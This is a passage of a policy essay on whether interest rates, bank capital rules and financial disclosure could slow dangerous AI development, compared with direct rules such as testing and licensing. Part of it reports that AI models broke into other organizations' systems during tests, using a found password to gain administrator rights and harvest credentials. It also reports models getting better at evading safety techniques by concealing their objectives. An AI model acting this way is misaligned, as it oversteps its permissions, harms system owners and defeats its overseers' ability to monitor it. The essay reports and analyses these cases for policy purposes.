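The largest source of funding is still the hyperscalers' own earnings. International Banker's *Financing the AI Boom* (2026) cites estimates from May that five of them would invest nearly $690 billion in 2026. That is 94 percent of their operating cash flow, up from 40 percent in 2023. They have other uses for cash, so they also borrow heavily. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects them to sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, more than double last year's amount. That equals about 44 percent of their planned investment, although some of the money may replace older debt. Banks arrange these sales but mostly pass the bonds on to funds and insurers,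 so a higher risk weight on bank loans would hardly affect this borrowing.

The Federal Reserve uses a wider definition that includes smaller borrowers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout*, reports that by October 2026 companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Such debt now makes up about 31 percent of new investment-grade bonds from nonfinancial companies.

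Younger AI developers raise money by selling shares, often to other AI firms. *Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) found that 55.2 percent of the money invested in AI firms from 2021 to 2025 came from other AI firms. Almost half of the money in deals between two AI firms went to a customer or supplier of the investor. Chipmakers also promise lenders that the chips a borrower pledges will keep a certain resale value, which lets a weak company borrow with a rich company's backing.

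Private credit is lending by investment funds rather than by banks or public bond markets. AI firms now account for 8 percent of it, according to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank and research center for central banks. Universal Asset Owners reports the figure in *BIS paper says off-balance-sheet AI debt concentrates risk on a few hyperscalers*. 虎嗅网 gives Basel III, the stricter capital standards that followed the 2008 crisis, as one reason these funds took over data center lending. If so, bank rules have already helped push AI finance out of banks once.

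The best figure for the banks themselves is the Fed's estimate that the largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to large technology firms, data center developers, private credit vehicles and utilities. This is much more than their lending for AI, because it includes technology companies' ordinary credit lines as well as their data centers. The total also built up over years, so it does not measure this year's new lending.

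### Debt outside the balance sheet

A hyperscaler can also get a data center without borrowing for it. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana cost about $27 billion to develop. Funds managed by Blue Owl, a private credit firm, own 80 percent of the joint venture that holds it, and Meta owns the rest. The venture raised money from PIMCO and other bond investors, and Meta's rent supports the repayments. Meta recorded an investment of only $2.37 billion in its accounts, according to Huxiu (虎嗅网).

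The Fed counted more than $1 trillion of leases that seven companies, including Meta, have signed but that haven't started. It counted another $2 trillion or more in guarantees and contracts that oblige a company to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. The Bank of England estimates slightly more than $4 trillion for the hyperscalers, but includes debt already on their books (EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026)). These totals aren't comparable with a year's spending, because the payments run for many years and some guarantees may never cost anything.

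A bank supervisor needs to know who holds the resulting debt. Lichtenberg lists high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (funds that lend to smaller firms) and other private debt vehicles as holders of the riskier parts. Bank capital rules don't apply to any of them, though banks lend to some.

### How much a bank rule could reach

The 2025 Morgan Stanley forecast used in the interest rate estimate also gives the most detailed breakdown available of data center funding by source. Of about $2.9 trillion in spending through 2028, Morgan Stanley expected $1.4 trillion to come from hyperscalers' cash flow, $800 billion from private credit, $200 billion from corporate bonds and $150 billion from securities backed by leases and buildings. The remaining $350 billion, or 12 percent, covered bank loans along with venture capital, private equity and state investors. The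 forecast is out of date, since hyperscalers will sell more bonds in 2026 alone than Morgan Stanley expected through 2028. Banks' true share is therefore probably below these figures.

In the low case, banks provide a third of that last 12 percent and no other funding. In the high case, they provide all of it and also fund a quarter of private credit through loans to private credit funds. The one-third and one-quarter shares are guesses.

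The other unknowns are how much banks would cut their lending and how much of it other lenders would replace. Evidence on both comes from Britain, where the bank supervisor used to set a separate capital requirement for each bank and sometimes changed it. *The International Transmission of Bank Capital Requirements* (Aiyar et al., 2014) found that raising a bank's requirement by 1 percentage point lowered the growth of its lending abroad by 5.5 percentage points. Raising the risk weight on data center loans from 100 to 150 percent raises the capital required for each loan by 5 percentage points, so the high case assumes banks cut this lending by 27.5 percent (5 × 5.5). The low case assumes a 5 percent cut.

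In *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (2014), Aiyar, Charles Calomiris and Tomasz Wieladek found that when British supervisors raised capital requirements for the banks they regulated, local branches of foreign banks, which were not subject to those requirements, replaced about a third of the lost credit. The high case uses this figure. But the study measured substitution only by those branches, and a data center developer can also turn to bond investors, insurers and private credit funds that already specialize in such deals. The low case therefore assumes that substitutes replace 90 percent of the lost credit.

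| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| AI spending that banks fund, directly or through other lenders | 4% | 19% |
| Cut in that lending after a 50-point rise in the risk weight | 5% | 27.5% |
| Part of the cut that other lenders replace | 90% | 33% |
| **Net cut in AI spending** | **0.02%** | **3.5%** |
| Net cut if banks stopped lending to AI altogether | 0.4% | 13% |

The higher risk weight would remove between $120 million and $21 billion a year from $600 billion of AI investment. Under the earlier conversion from compute to delay, that reduction would postpone a dangerous level of capability by between a few minutes and 13 days. If the banks withdrew completely, the delay would be between three hours and about seven weeks.

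The high figures assume that the rule slows every leading developer equally, which is even less realistic here than it was for interest rates. The companies that need bank loans are mostly those that build data centers and rent them out, and their customers could rent from someone else.

Unlike the general bank rule in the invented example, a risk weight on data center loans alone would barely affect inflation, so the central bank would have little reason to offset it. This advantage makes it an independent tool in Tinbergen's terms, although it is still a weak one.

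### What supervisors did in 2026

Official concern about AI debt grew during 2026. Ma (2026), in *Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt*, reports that in January Fed staff considered the vulnerabilities from business debt "moderate" and thought most technology firms could carry more debt. In a bulletin that month, *Financing the AI boom* (2026), the BIS also described the risks to financial stability as "moderate". By June the BIS was warning that an AI bust could disrupt credit as badly as the 2008 crisis, according to The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026). In November the Fed devoted part of its twice-yearly stability report to data center debt for the first time.

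The Fed still considers the banks sound. Their capital is near its historic high, according to 樊's *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值* (2026). EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that the Fed also examines the largest banks' AI exposures in its annual stress test. The test estimates each bank's losses in a severe recession and helps set its capital requirement, so more AI lending can already lead to more capital without a special rule. Campbell's *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that Fed governor Michael Barr wants bank rules kept strict and warned in June that lower requirements could produce a credit "sugar high."

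In November, the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" while it was reducing bank capital requirements to support economic growth. Radar Digital's *BoE warns about AI debt and proposes reducing capital requirements* (2026) puts the possible extra lending at £175 billion. Because the Bank was already using capital requirements to pursue growth, tightening them for AI safety would have meant reversing a decision it had just made.

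European Central Bank Vice President Boris Vujčić also spoke in November about shifts in AI funding, cyber threats, and reliance on a few technology providers (EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026)).

These rules are meant to protect financial stability. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) mentions the difficulty of aligning and controlling AI agents, which is close to capability risk, but treats it as a source of cyber and operational problems for the financial system. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (May 2026) defines a stable system as one that can give households and businesses the financing they need to invest and grow, even after a shock. A supervisor who achieves this keeps financing available to AI companies too.

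### Gomes's case for knowing more

Joao Gomes, a finance professor at the Wharton School, drew a different lesson from the same risks in *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom* (Gomes, August 2026). He argued that the Fed understood banks, housing and mortgages well because of the 2008 crisis, but knew far too little about the private markets financing AI. He said it needed better data on who had lent to whom, how much of the money was borrowed, and how losses would spread if AI revenues disappointed or chips became obsolete early. He thought raising interest rates was no substitute, because it could set off the failures that the Fed didn't understand and would make productive investment more expensive. He also wrote that central bankers "have no business choosing which AI projects deserve funding."

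Gomes wrote that the task is "to match instruments to problems," which is close to Mundell's advice. The Fed's November report provides some of the information Gomes asked for, although it too found private credit hard to measure.

Gomes's argument also counts against a capital rule for AI safety, since a supervisor can't put a special weight on loans it can't identify. A bank's loan to a credit fund may end up financing a data center or a chain of dental practices. But he assumes that AI investment benefits the country, and his main fear is that the United States will permanently lose it to other countries. Someone who thinks AI is advancing dangerously fast won't see slower investment as a harm. They still have to worry about his point that the investment may go abroad, because AI capabilities would then grow about as fast worldwide as before.

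### Safer banks, same models

A rule that protects banks from AI losses could leave capability untouched, and the conflict goes deeper than leakage. A supervisor concerned with soundness gives a low weight to a loan that a very rich company is sure to repay, and a high weight to a loan that depends on one shaky tenant. For capability risk the order is closer to the reverse. The richest companies train many of the most capable models, and the shaky tenant may be running customer service software. No single risk weight can rank loans by both. (Some proposals would instead make AI developers themselves hold capital against the harm they might cause, which is a rule for AI companies and not for banks.)

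Such a rule might even help AI companies in the long run by making their financing more durable. A bank with plenty of capital can keep lending after loans go bad, when a bank with little would have to stop. The lending that the rule pushes out of banks may also move to more stable sources. Hyperion's bonds, for example, run for about 24 years, according to The Straits Times' *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026). Their holders can sell them to one another in a panic but can't demand early repayment just because they have lost confidence in AI.

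Suppose that in any year there is a 10 percent chance of a bust that halves AI investment, and that stronger banks reduce the chance to 8 percent. Stronger banks then raise average AI investment by about 1 percentage point. These probabilities are invented, but the gain is 50 times the cut in the low case above, and more than a quarter of the cut in the high case. Leaving banks weak in the hope of a crash would still be perverse, for the same reasons that applied to interest rates.

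### The comparison with climate policy

For about a decade, economists have studied a very similar proposal to use bank rules and central bank purchases to reduce carbon emissions. Martin Oehmke and Marcus Opp's *Green Capital Requirements* (2022) models banks that lend to clean and dirty firms. Because bank capital is scarce, the banks lend first to the firms that earn them the most per dollar of capital, and continue in that order until the capital runs out.

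Raising the capital requirement on one kind of loan can lead a bank to cut another kind. In an example with invented numbers, a bank with $20 million of capital and a 10 percent requirement lends $100 million to an oil company and $100 million to a wind farm. The supervisor then raises the requirement on the oil loan to 15 percent. If the oil company is still the more profitable customer, the bank keeps the whole loan, which now takes up $15 million of its capital. The remaining $5 million supports only a $50 million loan to the wind farm. The bank is safer, but emissions are no lower. If the higher requirement applied to data center loans instead, the bank could end up lending less to small businesses.

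Oehmke and Opp conclude that capital requirements can deal with the financial risks of climate change but are a poor way to cut emissions. A carbon tax cuts emissions more effectively because it makes polluting more expensive, rather than changing who can borrow.

*Climate Change Mitigation* (Abiry, Ferdinandusse and colleagues, 2022) uses a model of the world economy and climate to estimate the effect of a related policy. In the model, a central bank moves its holdings from the dirty sector to the clean one. Private investors respond by taking some of their own money out of the clean sector, which offsets part of the effect. The policy lowers the global temperature by 0.04 degrees Celsius by 2100. A modest worldwide tax of $50 per tonne of carbon (less than $14 per tonne of carbon dioxide) is four times as effective.

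Both results come from models, and real measurements are scarce because few regulators have tied capital to pollution. In Brazil, a partial exception, the central bank told large banks to consider environmental risks when they assess how much capital they need. Miguel, Pedraza and Ruiz-Ortega (2022), in *Climate-Change Regulations*, found that those banks moved credit away from exposed industries, but pollution falls only if the firms can't borrow from someone else. The European Union has tried a discount for small companies, cutting the capital that banks need for loans to them by about 24 percent from 2014. Two years later, the European Banking Authority found no evidence that this had increased lending to small companies compared with large ones.

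The comparison with AI is loose, because AI differs in ways that could make financial policy either more or less effective. AI companies are growing so fast that they need far more new money than an established oil producer, which gives lenders more influence over them. But capability risk depends mostly on a few leading developers, so cutting off funding to weaker ones may achieve nothing, whereas preventing a tonne of carbon helps a little whoever would have emitted it. Climate policy can also steer money toward a clean substitute, but AI has no equivalent, since the same chips can train a dangerous model or a harmless one.

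Oehmke and Opp also offer the best defense of bank rules. A government that wants to tax carbon may hold back if the tax would ruin banks that have lent to polluters, and those banks then have little reason to stop lending to them. If the banks have enough capital to absorb the losses, the threat of a tax becomes credible, so financial policy supports the direct policy instead of replacing it.

The same could apply to AI. A law that let a regulator block training runs could make some data centers much less valuable, and the largest American banks have close to $1 trillion at stake in the wider industry. Legislators would certainly hear that such a law might cause a banking crisis. Supervisors could weaken that objection in advance by requiring banks to hold more capital against these loans. Doing so would be within their mandate, because the purpose would be to protect the banks. This seems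 a much stronger reason for a capital rule than the few days of delay it might bring. The rule would help less if more of the loans moved outside the banks, because life insurers and their policyholders would then object instead.

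## Estimating what financial disclosure does

Interest rates and bank capital rules can slow AI only by making money scarcer. Financial disclosure is meant to change how managers spend money, through the reactions of investors and the public, without changing how much is available. In principle, this could help with goals that scarcer money might set back, such as protecting model weights or keeping dangerous models off the market. Disclosure also has almost no effect on inflation.

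### From a report to a change of course

The company first has to report the risk. US securities law mostly requires companies to disclose material information, which a reasonable investor would probably consider important. A danger to outsiders is material only if it could also cost the company a significant amount of money. A fault in a model might ruin a startup but be immaterial to Alphabet, which earns most of its revenue from advertising.

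Disclosure also has an effect only if investors care about what they read. Suppose an AI accident would cost the world $10 trillion, and a safety measure costing $2 billion would lower its probability by 0.1 percentage points. The measure is worth $10 billion to the world. But the shareholders of a company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than $1 trillion, so the measure is worth at most $1 billion to them, and they would reject it on financial grounds. Better disclosure wouldn't change their minds, because they already know all the numbers.

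Large index funds are a partial exception. They own shares in most listed companies, so an accident at one AI developer would also damage their other holdings, which gives them a financial reason to want the safety measure. This reason disappears in the worst case, human extinction, because an investor who sold AI shares for fear of it would make no money even if the fear proved correct.

Investors could read a disclosed safety risk as a warning or as a reason to buy. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models, and that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

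Finally, for disclosure to work, managers have to fear how investors will react. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the co-founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic elects a majority of the board. Shareholders who dislike Anthropic's safety record can sell their shares, but they can't outvote the founders on most matters. The arrangement also protects managers who want to slow down from shareholders who want faster growth.

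### Mine safety and carbon emissions

Governments have used financial disclosure for non-financial ends before, with some encouraging results. The Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform law of 2010, required mine owners that report to the SEC to include their safety records in their financial reports. These records were already public, so researchers could isolate the effect of showing them to investors. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues found that injuries and citations for safety violations each fell by about 11 percent relative to mines whose owners don't report to the SEC. Productivity seems to have fallen as well. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* describes a version of the study that covered 151 mine owners and found a 13 percent fall in injuries.

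Investors did react to the disclosures. An early version of the paper, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, examined share prices around the disclosure of "imminent danger" orders, which inspectors issue when miners are at immediate risk. The mine owner's market value fell by 0.39 percent on average, or $39 million for a company worth $10 billion.

A disaster changes mines more than disclosure does. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* estimates that in the second year after a disaster, accident rates at other mines in the same state were 18 to 80 percent lower. Even the low end of that range is well above the 11 percent estimated for disclosure. Productivity also fell by 11 percent, which cost about two and a half times as much as the extra safety was worth.

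In 2013 Britain made its listed companies publish their greenhouse gas emissions. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared these companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. The British companies cut their emissions by about 8 percent relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross margins.

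The size of this effect is uncertain. In an earlier draft, Downar and colleagues estimated it at 14 to 18 percent, depending on the specification, and Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, estimated it at about 16 percent. Britain also introduced a minimum carbon price for power stations in 2013, which makes the effect of disclosure harder to isolate. But all of these estimates show a reduction in emissions. *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* attributes the cuts to pressure from institutional investors, competitors and the wider public. Companies that turned out to emit less than their industry peers also earned unusually high share returns, and those that emitted more earned unusually low ones.

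### How the conflict minerals rule went wrong

Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* presents the mine results as a sign that this kind of disclosure works. Another section of the same law had much worse results. It required companies to investigate and report whether the tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold in their products came from the Democratic Republic of Congo or its neighbors, where armed groups profited from the mines.

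Many companies responded by stopping their purchases from the region. The Congolese government also suspended mining in the east of the country for about six months. Dominic Parker, Jeremy Foltz and David Elsea (2016), in *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights*, compared villages near the affected mines with other villages, before and after the law. They found that the probability of infant death near the mines rose by at least 143 percent, perhaps because mothers could afford less health care. Nik Stoop, Marijke Verpoorten and Peter van der Windt (2018), in *More legislation, more violence?*, found 44 percent more battles and 51 percent more looting in territories with an average number of gold mines. One explanation is that armed groups had lived by taxing miners and turned to robbery when they lost that income. Because the government also suspended mining, it is hard to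 tell how much of the damage the disclosure rule itself caused, but the boycott alone took work away from very poor people.

The mine safety and carbon rules had an advantage over the conflict minerals rule because people could count the outcome, and a separate regulator was already counting much of it. Federal inspectors visit American mines several times a year and write the citations themselves. The EU's carbon market already required large European industrial plants to have their emissions checked. With conflict minerals, an electronics company had to ask its suppliers, who asked theirs, and most companies never found out whether their purchases had paid for weapons. This table compares the three rules with a possible rule on AI incidents, such as a model breaking into a real computer system during a test.

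| Rule | What companies report | Who does the counting | Easiest way to look better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine safety | Citations and other safety records | Mostly federal inspectors | Run a safer mine |
| UK carbon | Tonnes of greenhouse gas | Companies, with outside checks on large plants | Burn less fuel, or sell a dirty plant |
| Conflict minerals | Origin of the minerals | Companies, relying on suppliers | Stop buying from the region |
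| AI incidents | No agreed measure yet | Mostly the developers | Test less |

The last entry is the most worrying for AI. Suppose one developer runs 1,000 safety tests and finds 20 failures, while another runs 100 tests and finds 3. The second developer reports fewer failures, although its models fail more often (3 percent of the time instead of 2). A rule that required developers to report only the number of failures would reward the second developer for testing less. The rule would also have to cover the number and difficulty of the tests, and preferably someone other than the developer would run them.

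Courts could also limit what a rule can require developers to say. In 2014 a federal appeals court struck down the part of the conflict minerals rule that made companies state that certain products had "not been found to be" conflict free, because this requirement violated their freedom of speech. Courts might strike down a rule that made developers call their own models dangerous on the same grounds. Requiring them to disclose test results would probably carry less legal risk.

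### What AI companies tell investors

Two companies that train frontier models have published prospectuses, the documents that describe a company to investors before it first sells shares to the public. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026, and Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October. OpenAI has also filed, but confidentially, so the public can't read the document yet (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*).

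Anthropic's warnings are unusually long and dramatic. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counts 93 pages of risk factors, against 38 in SpaceX's prospectus. They run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public. The filing warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," and *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Anthropic acknowledges this concern among its own staff. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* had included a similar warning as satire, in which an AI company couldn't guarantee that its products wouldn't end civilization.

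Investors can still learn very little from long warnings. A company that has warned its investors is harder to sue, so lawyers have good reason to include every danger they can think of. Suppose an investor believes there is a 20 percent chance that a developer's safeguards are poor. If 95 percent of developers with poor safeguards and 90 percent of those with good ones would publish a warning, reading one raises the investor's estimate only to 21 percent. Now suppose the developer instead publishes the result of a test that 60 percent of developers with poor safeguards would fail, but only 10 percent of those with good ones. A failed test raises the estimate from 20 to 60 percent.

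The 93 pages may only reflect Anthropic's greater willingness to talk about the danger, so they don't show that Claude is more dangerous than xAI's models.

Some of the filing is much more specific. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills describes one case in which a model found a password, used it to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight. It also told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result." Investors and regulators can ask useful questions about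 statements like these.

Anthropic's safety reports go further than the prospectus, which is mainly about what could happen to shareholders' money. In a risk report centered on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic goes through numbered pathways by which a model could cause harm, such as sabotaging another AI developer's research or a major government's decisions. It also describes its safeguards and how they have changed since the previous report. Outsiders can compare this information with the next report.

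Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as Anthropic's attempt to sound like a normal company by playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, and by treating alignment mostly as an ordinary problem. Mowshowitz also concluded that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. About five weeks later, Anthropic postponed its next training run on its own. Mowshowitz had read hundreds of pages closely and still drew the wrong conclusion about the decision that mattered most for safety, though a six-week delay is a small exception to the policy Mowshowitz described.

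Securities law requires the filing to focus on shareholders, and Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, wants AI companies to write a second prospectus for the public. That would address the materiality problem, because a danger would belong in the document even if it cost shareholders nothing. But the second prospectus would need its own enforcement, since people who hold no shares can't sue if it is misleading. That would make it close to a dedicated AI rule, like the state laws that already require developers to publish safety frameworks.

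### Do share prices respond to safety news?

Anthropic's share sale gave investors a good opportunity to penalise danger, but the company raised a record sum less than a month after warning them about human extinction. The shares also rose on their first day, even though the main American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The warnings may still have lowered the price, since nobody knows what investors would have paid without them. But Anthropic's staff had been talking about the danger for years, so investors probably learned little from the prospectus.

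Anthropic's postponement of its training run is a better test, because it was news to investors. The shares opened about 7 percent higher on 30 November. Investors may have been rewarding caution, or they may have been buying a more capable company, which would be the opposite of what a safety rule needs. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports weekend rumors that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption.

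The rise could also be noise. Researchers who study share prices subtract the whole market's movement from the share's and check whether what remains is unusual for that share. Anthropic's shares had been trading for only eleven days, so there was hardly any price history for comparison. If they typically moved by about 4 percent a day, they would rise or fall by at least 7 percent on roughly one day in twelve without any special news.

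Investors' response to Anthropic's revenue is easier to interpret. Revenue grew by 45 percent over the third quarter, slower than before, and Mowshowitz reports that prediction markets marked the company down by about 4 percent. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must weigh humanity's long-term interests against shareholders' profits. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might pay less for the shares because of this, which would be a small penalty for promising to be careful.

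Lenders show even less sign of caring about safety. The rising cost of insuring Oracle's debt and the extra yield on Amazon's bonds, discussed above, reflect worries about how much the companies owe. Lenders want to be repaid, and a dangerous but lucrative model doesn't threaten repayment until something goes wrong.

### How disclosure could help the other tools

If AI developers responded like mine owners or British companies, a well-designed rule might reduce the incidents it counts by about 10 percent. That is a high estimate, because mines and factories had better measures and outside inspectors. The low estimate is zero, or slightly worse if developers test less. We can't infer much about catastrophes from either figure. A mine that fixes its ventilation reduces both its citations and the risk of an explosion, but nobody knows whether the AI failures that are easy to count have the same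 causes as the ones that could kill many people.

Disclosure could even speed up the development of AI capabilities, because investors pay more for shares in a company they understand. Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it could sell shares to the public, and much of the money it raised will probably pay for compute.

The better case for disclosure is that it would make the effects of other tools easier to estimate. Under Brainard's formula, if better data cut the standard deviation of a tool's effect from 100 to 50 percent of the average effect, the best dose would rise from 50 to 80 percent of the full dose. The expected squared miss would fall from 50 to 20 percent of what it would be if the policymaker did nothing. Better data might also show that the average effect is close to zero, in which case the policymaker could stop using the tool.

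Anthropic's prospectus has already supplied some data of this kind. It disclosed about $750 billion of computing commitments, and some of the contracts require minimum payments even if customers don't want the capacity. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also had $131 billion on hand before it sold shares. A developer with that much cash, and with contracts it can't easily cancel, would hardly cut its spending if interest rates rose by one percentage point. This is another reason to expect the true effect of a rate rise to be near the low estimate. The contracts also show where a financial shock could spread, because missing certain payments could trigger defaults on Anthropic's other obligations.

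A rule could require every large developer to report similar figures in a standard form. The most useful figure would be the split of compute among capability research, safety research and customers, which Larsen and Dean want companies to publish. An analyst could then use the reported split instead of the guess that accounts for most of the gap between the low and high estimates of delay. Companies already pay auditors to check their accounts, so adding figures on spending would cost little. But auditors would need technical experts to help them check how developers use their chips.

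Existing powers cover only some of the disclosures that would help with AI safety. The SEC can ask for figures that matter to investors, and computing commitments clearly do. Congress had to pass a law to put mine safety records and conflict minerals into company reports, and it might have to do the same for results of tests for bioweapons knowledge. Most of the SEC's rules also wouldn't apply to developers that haven't sold shares or bonds to the public. A regulator would have to receive some of the information in confidence, because publishing the gaps in a developer's security would help anyone who wanted to steal its models.

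## Comparing financial tools with rules aimed at AI directly

Under the high estimates above, a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates would delay dangerous AI capabilities by about three weeks, and a higher risk weight on data center loans would delay them by about 13 days. Delays this short could still be worthwhile if nothing else were available, so the value of these tools depends on how rules written for AI would affect the same targets. Economists have a general principle for making this comparison.

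### Correcting a harm at its source

Under the targeting principle, a government should correct a harm as close to its source as possible, because a less direct tool also changes things that didn't need correcting. Econlib's *Jagdish Bhagwati* traces the principle to a 1963 article on tariffs by Bhagwati, a trade economist, and his colleague Ramaswami.

Suppose that making steel teaches workers skills that later benefit other industries, so that without government intervention a country makes too little steel. A subsidy for steel production corrects this. A tariff on imported steel also raises domestic production, but it makes steel more expensive for builders and carmakers, who then use too little of it. For such a case, Bhagwati (1969), in *The Generalized Theory of Distortions and Welfare*, ranks the production subsidy first. A tariff and a subsidy for one of the industry's inputs share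 second place, because theory alone can't determine which is better. A tax or subsidy on buying steel doesn't help, since steelmakers can sell at the world price regardless of domestic demand, and a large one leaves the country worse off than doing nothing.

Bhagwati has a matching result for a government that wants to hold some quantity at a chosen level for noneconomic reasons, such as defense. The cheapest way is to act on that quantity directly. For AI, this means restricting or taxing compute instead of making borrowing more expensive. In the earlier example, a one-point rise in the required return made chips about 3 percent more expensive to own. A 3 percent levy on the cost of compute would have about the same effect. It would also apply to companies that pay in cash, without affecting mortgages.

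Costinot and Werning (2026), in *Should We Tax Trade?*, call using trade policy for domestic problems "acupuncture with a fork." They also show how the case for the fork shrinks when a needle is available. When a tariff is meant to reduce some harmful activity, such as pollution, the best tariff is:

tariff = (harm − direct tax) × change in the activity per unit of imports

If a polluter already pays a direct tax equal to the harm that one more unit of the activity does to others, the best tariff is zero. If the tax covers 80 percent of that harm, the best tariff is a fifth of what it would be without the tax. Likewise, the case for using a financial tool on AI depends on how much capability risk the dedicated AI rules leave uncorrected, multiplied by the tool's effect size.

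Costinot and Werning accept two limits to the principle. The first is that a government may lack precisely targeted tools. In one case they worked through, a government could help workers hurt by Chinese imports only through income taxes and tariffs. A tariff was justified, but the best rate was 0.07 percent. The second limit is that a government can't directly tax or regulate what happens abroad. An American agency can't inspect a model that a Chinese developer trains at home, so controls on chip exports or on access to the American market may be the closest tools it has. This second limit doesn't strengthen the case for using interest rates, which also have little influence on Chinese developers.

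People also disagree about the source of capability risk. Truth on the Market argues that the danger usually comes from access to particular capabilities, not from the existence of a model. It suggests checking who uses the most sensitive ones, much as banks check their customers' identities. That seems right for misuse, but the Claude models that broke into other organizations' systems did so during tests, without any customer's involvement. A rule can prevent that kind of harm only if it covers what developers do before release.

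### Testing, taxes and liability in one model

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, compare several direct rules in a single model. A developer has designed an AI product that may harm people who don't use it, and nobody knows by how much. In the first of two periods the developer can sell to everyone or only to a small test group. A larger group is more likely to reveal the harm but also causes more of it. In the second period the developer can sell to everyone or withdraw the product. Selling to one more user is good for society if:

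v ≥ (N + χ)h

Here v is what the product is worth to the user, N is the number of households, and h is the expected harm to each household from one more user. The term χ is 1 if the developer suffers the harm like everyone else and 0 if it doesn't. An unregulated developer compares v only with χh, so it ignores the harm to the N households. It is also more optimistic than the regulator about h, by an amount the regulator can't observe.

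Liability works perfectly in this model if the developer shares the regulator's beliefs and can pay for all the damage. Suppose that a product is worth $100 billion, and that the regulator sees a 1 percent chance that it will cause $20 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $200 billion, so the product should stay off the market. A developer that puts the chance at 0.1 percent expects to pay $20 billion and releases it. A developer that agrees with the regulator but has only $1 trillion to lose expects to pay $10 billion, and also releases it. (These numbers are invented.)

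A tax on expected harm is paid in advance, so it doesn't depend on the developer having enough money after a catastrophe. But the right tax depends on how optimistic each developer is, and developers would overstate their worries to pay less. If the regulator sets one rate for everyone, some test groups will be too large and others too small. In the second period, the best tax is either zero or all of the developer's revenue from the product, which amounts to a ban.

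The best policy is mandatory testing followed by approval. The regulator limits the size of the test group, studies the results, and then permits or forbids a full release. The regulator can do this without knowing what the developer believes. Developers sometimes limit the initial release voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic, which released its Claude Mythos model only to a restricted group in April 2026.

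This ranking depends on strong assumptions. In the model, the regulator's beliefs determine how good each outcome is, so blocking a good product counts as the right decision if the regulator overestimates the danger. The model also assumes that a developer can take back an early release. If the developer can't, as when it publishes an AI system's weights, testing on users loses its value, and the regulator has to either allow the product or forbid it.

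An earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), reached a different conclusion. In its model, everyone agrees about the risks, but the developer also chooses how novel its product will be. Approval alone then isn't enough, because developers still design products that are too risky. Mandatory testing combined with liability comes close to the best outcome, even if developers can't pay for all the damage. The earlier version addresses reckless design, while the later one addresses optimistic developers. A legislature worried about both problems has a reason to combine testing, approval and liability, much as Tinbergen's rule would suggest.

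Neither version includes a financial tool, but the 2023 version has a development cost, which higher interest rates would increase. A developer has already spent that money when it decides whether to release a product, so the higher cost can affect only the design, not the release. More novel products cost more to develop, so higher rates lead to less novelty. But a regulator that can test products and withdraw the harmful ones may want more novelty than an unregulated developer would choose, in which case higher rates would push design in the wrong direction.

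### The tools side by side

The table compares six direct tools with the three financial ones. Under licensing, a developer needs the government's permission to train or sell a frontier model. In an audit, outsiders check whether a developer follows its safety plan. In most laws, a compute threshold only determines who is covered, but a government could also use one to limit training, which is the use the table compares.

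| Tool | Target it moves | How directly | Main side effect | How soon it can start | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Dangerous releases | Very | Useful products arrive later | Months after a law passes | Use the model only inside the company |
| Licensing | Releases, security of weights | Very | Protects established developers | A year or more after a law passes | Move abroad |
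| Compute limit | Capability growth | Fairly | Blocks harmless large models too | Months after a law passes | Better algorithms, smaller models |
| Incident reporting | Releases and security, through better information | Indirectly | May discourage testing | In force in California | Test less |
| Independent audits | Security of weights, honesty of safety plans | Fairly | Outsiders see secrets | 2028 in Illinois | Pick a lenient auditor |
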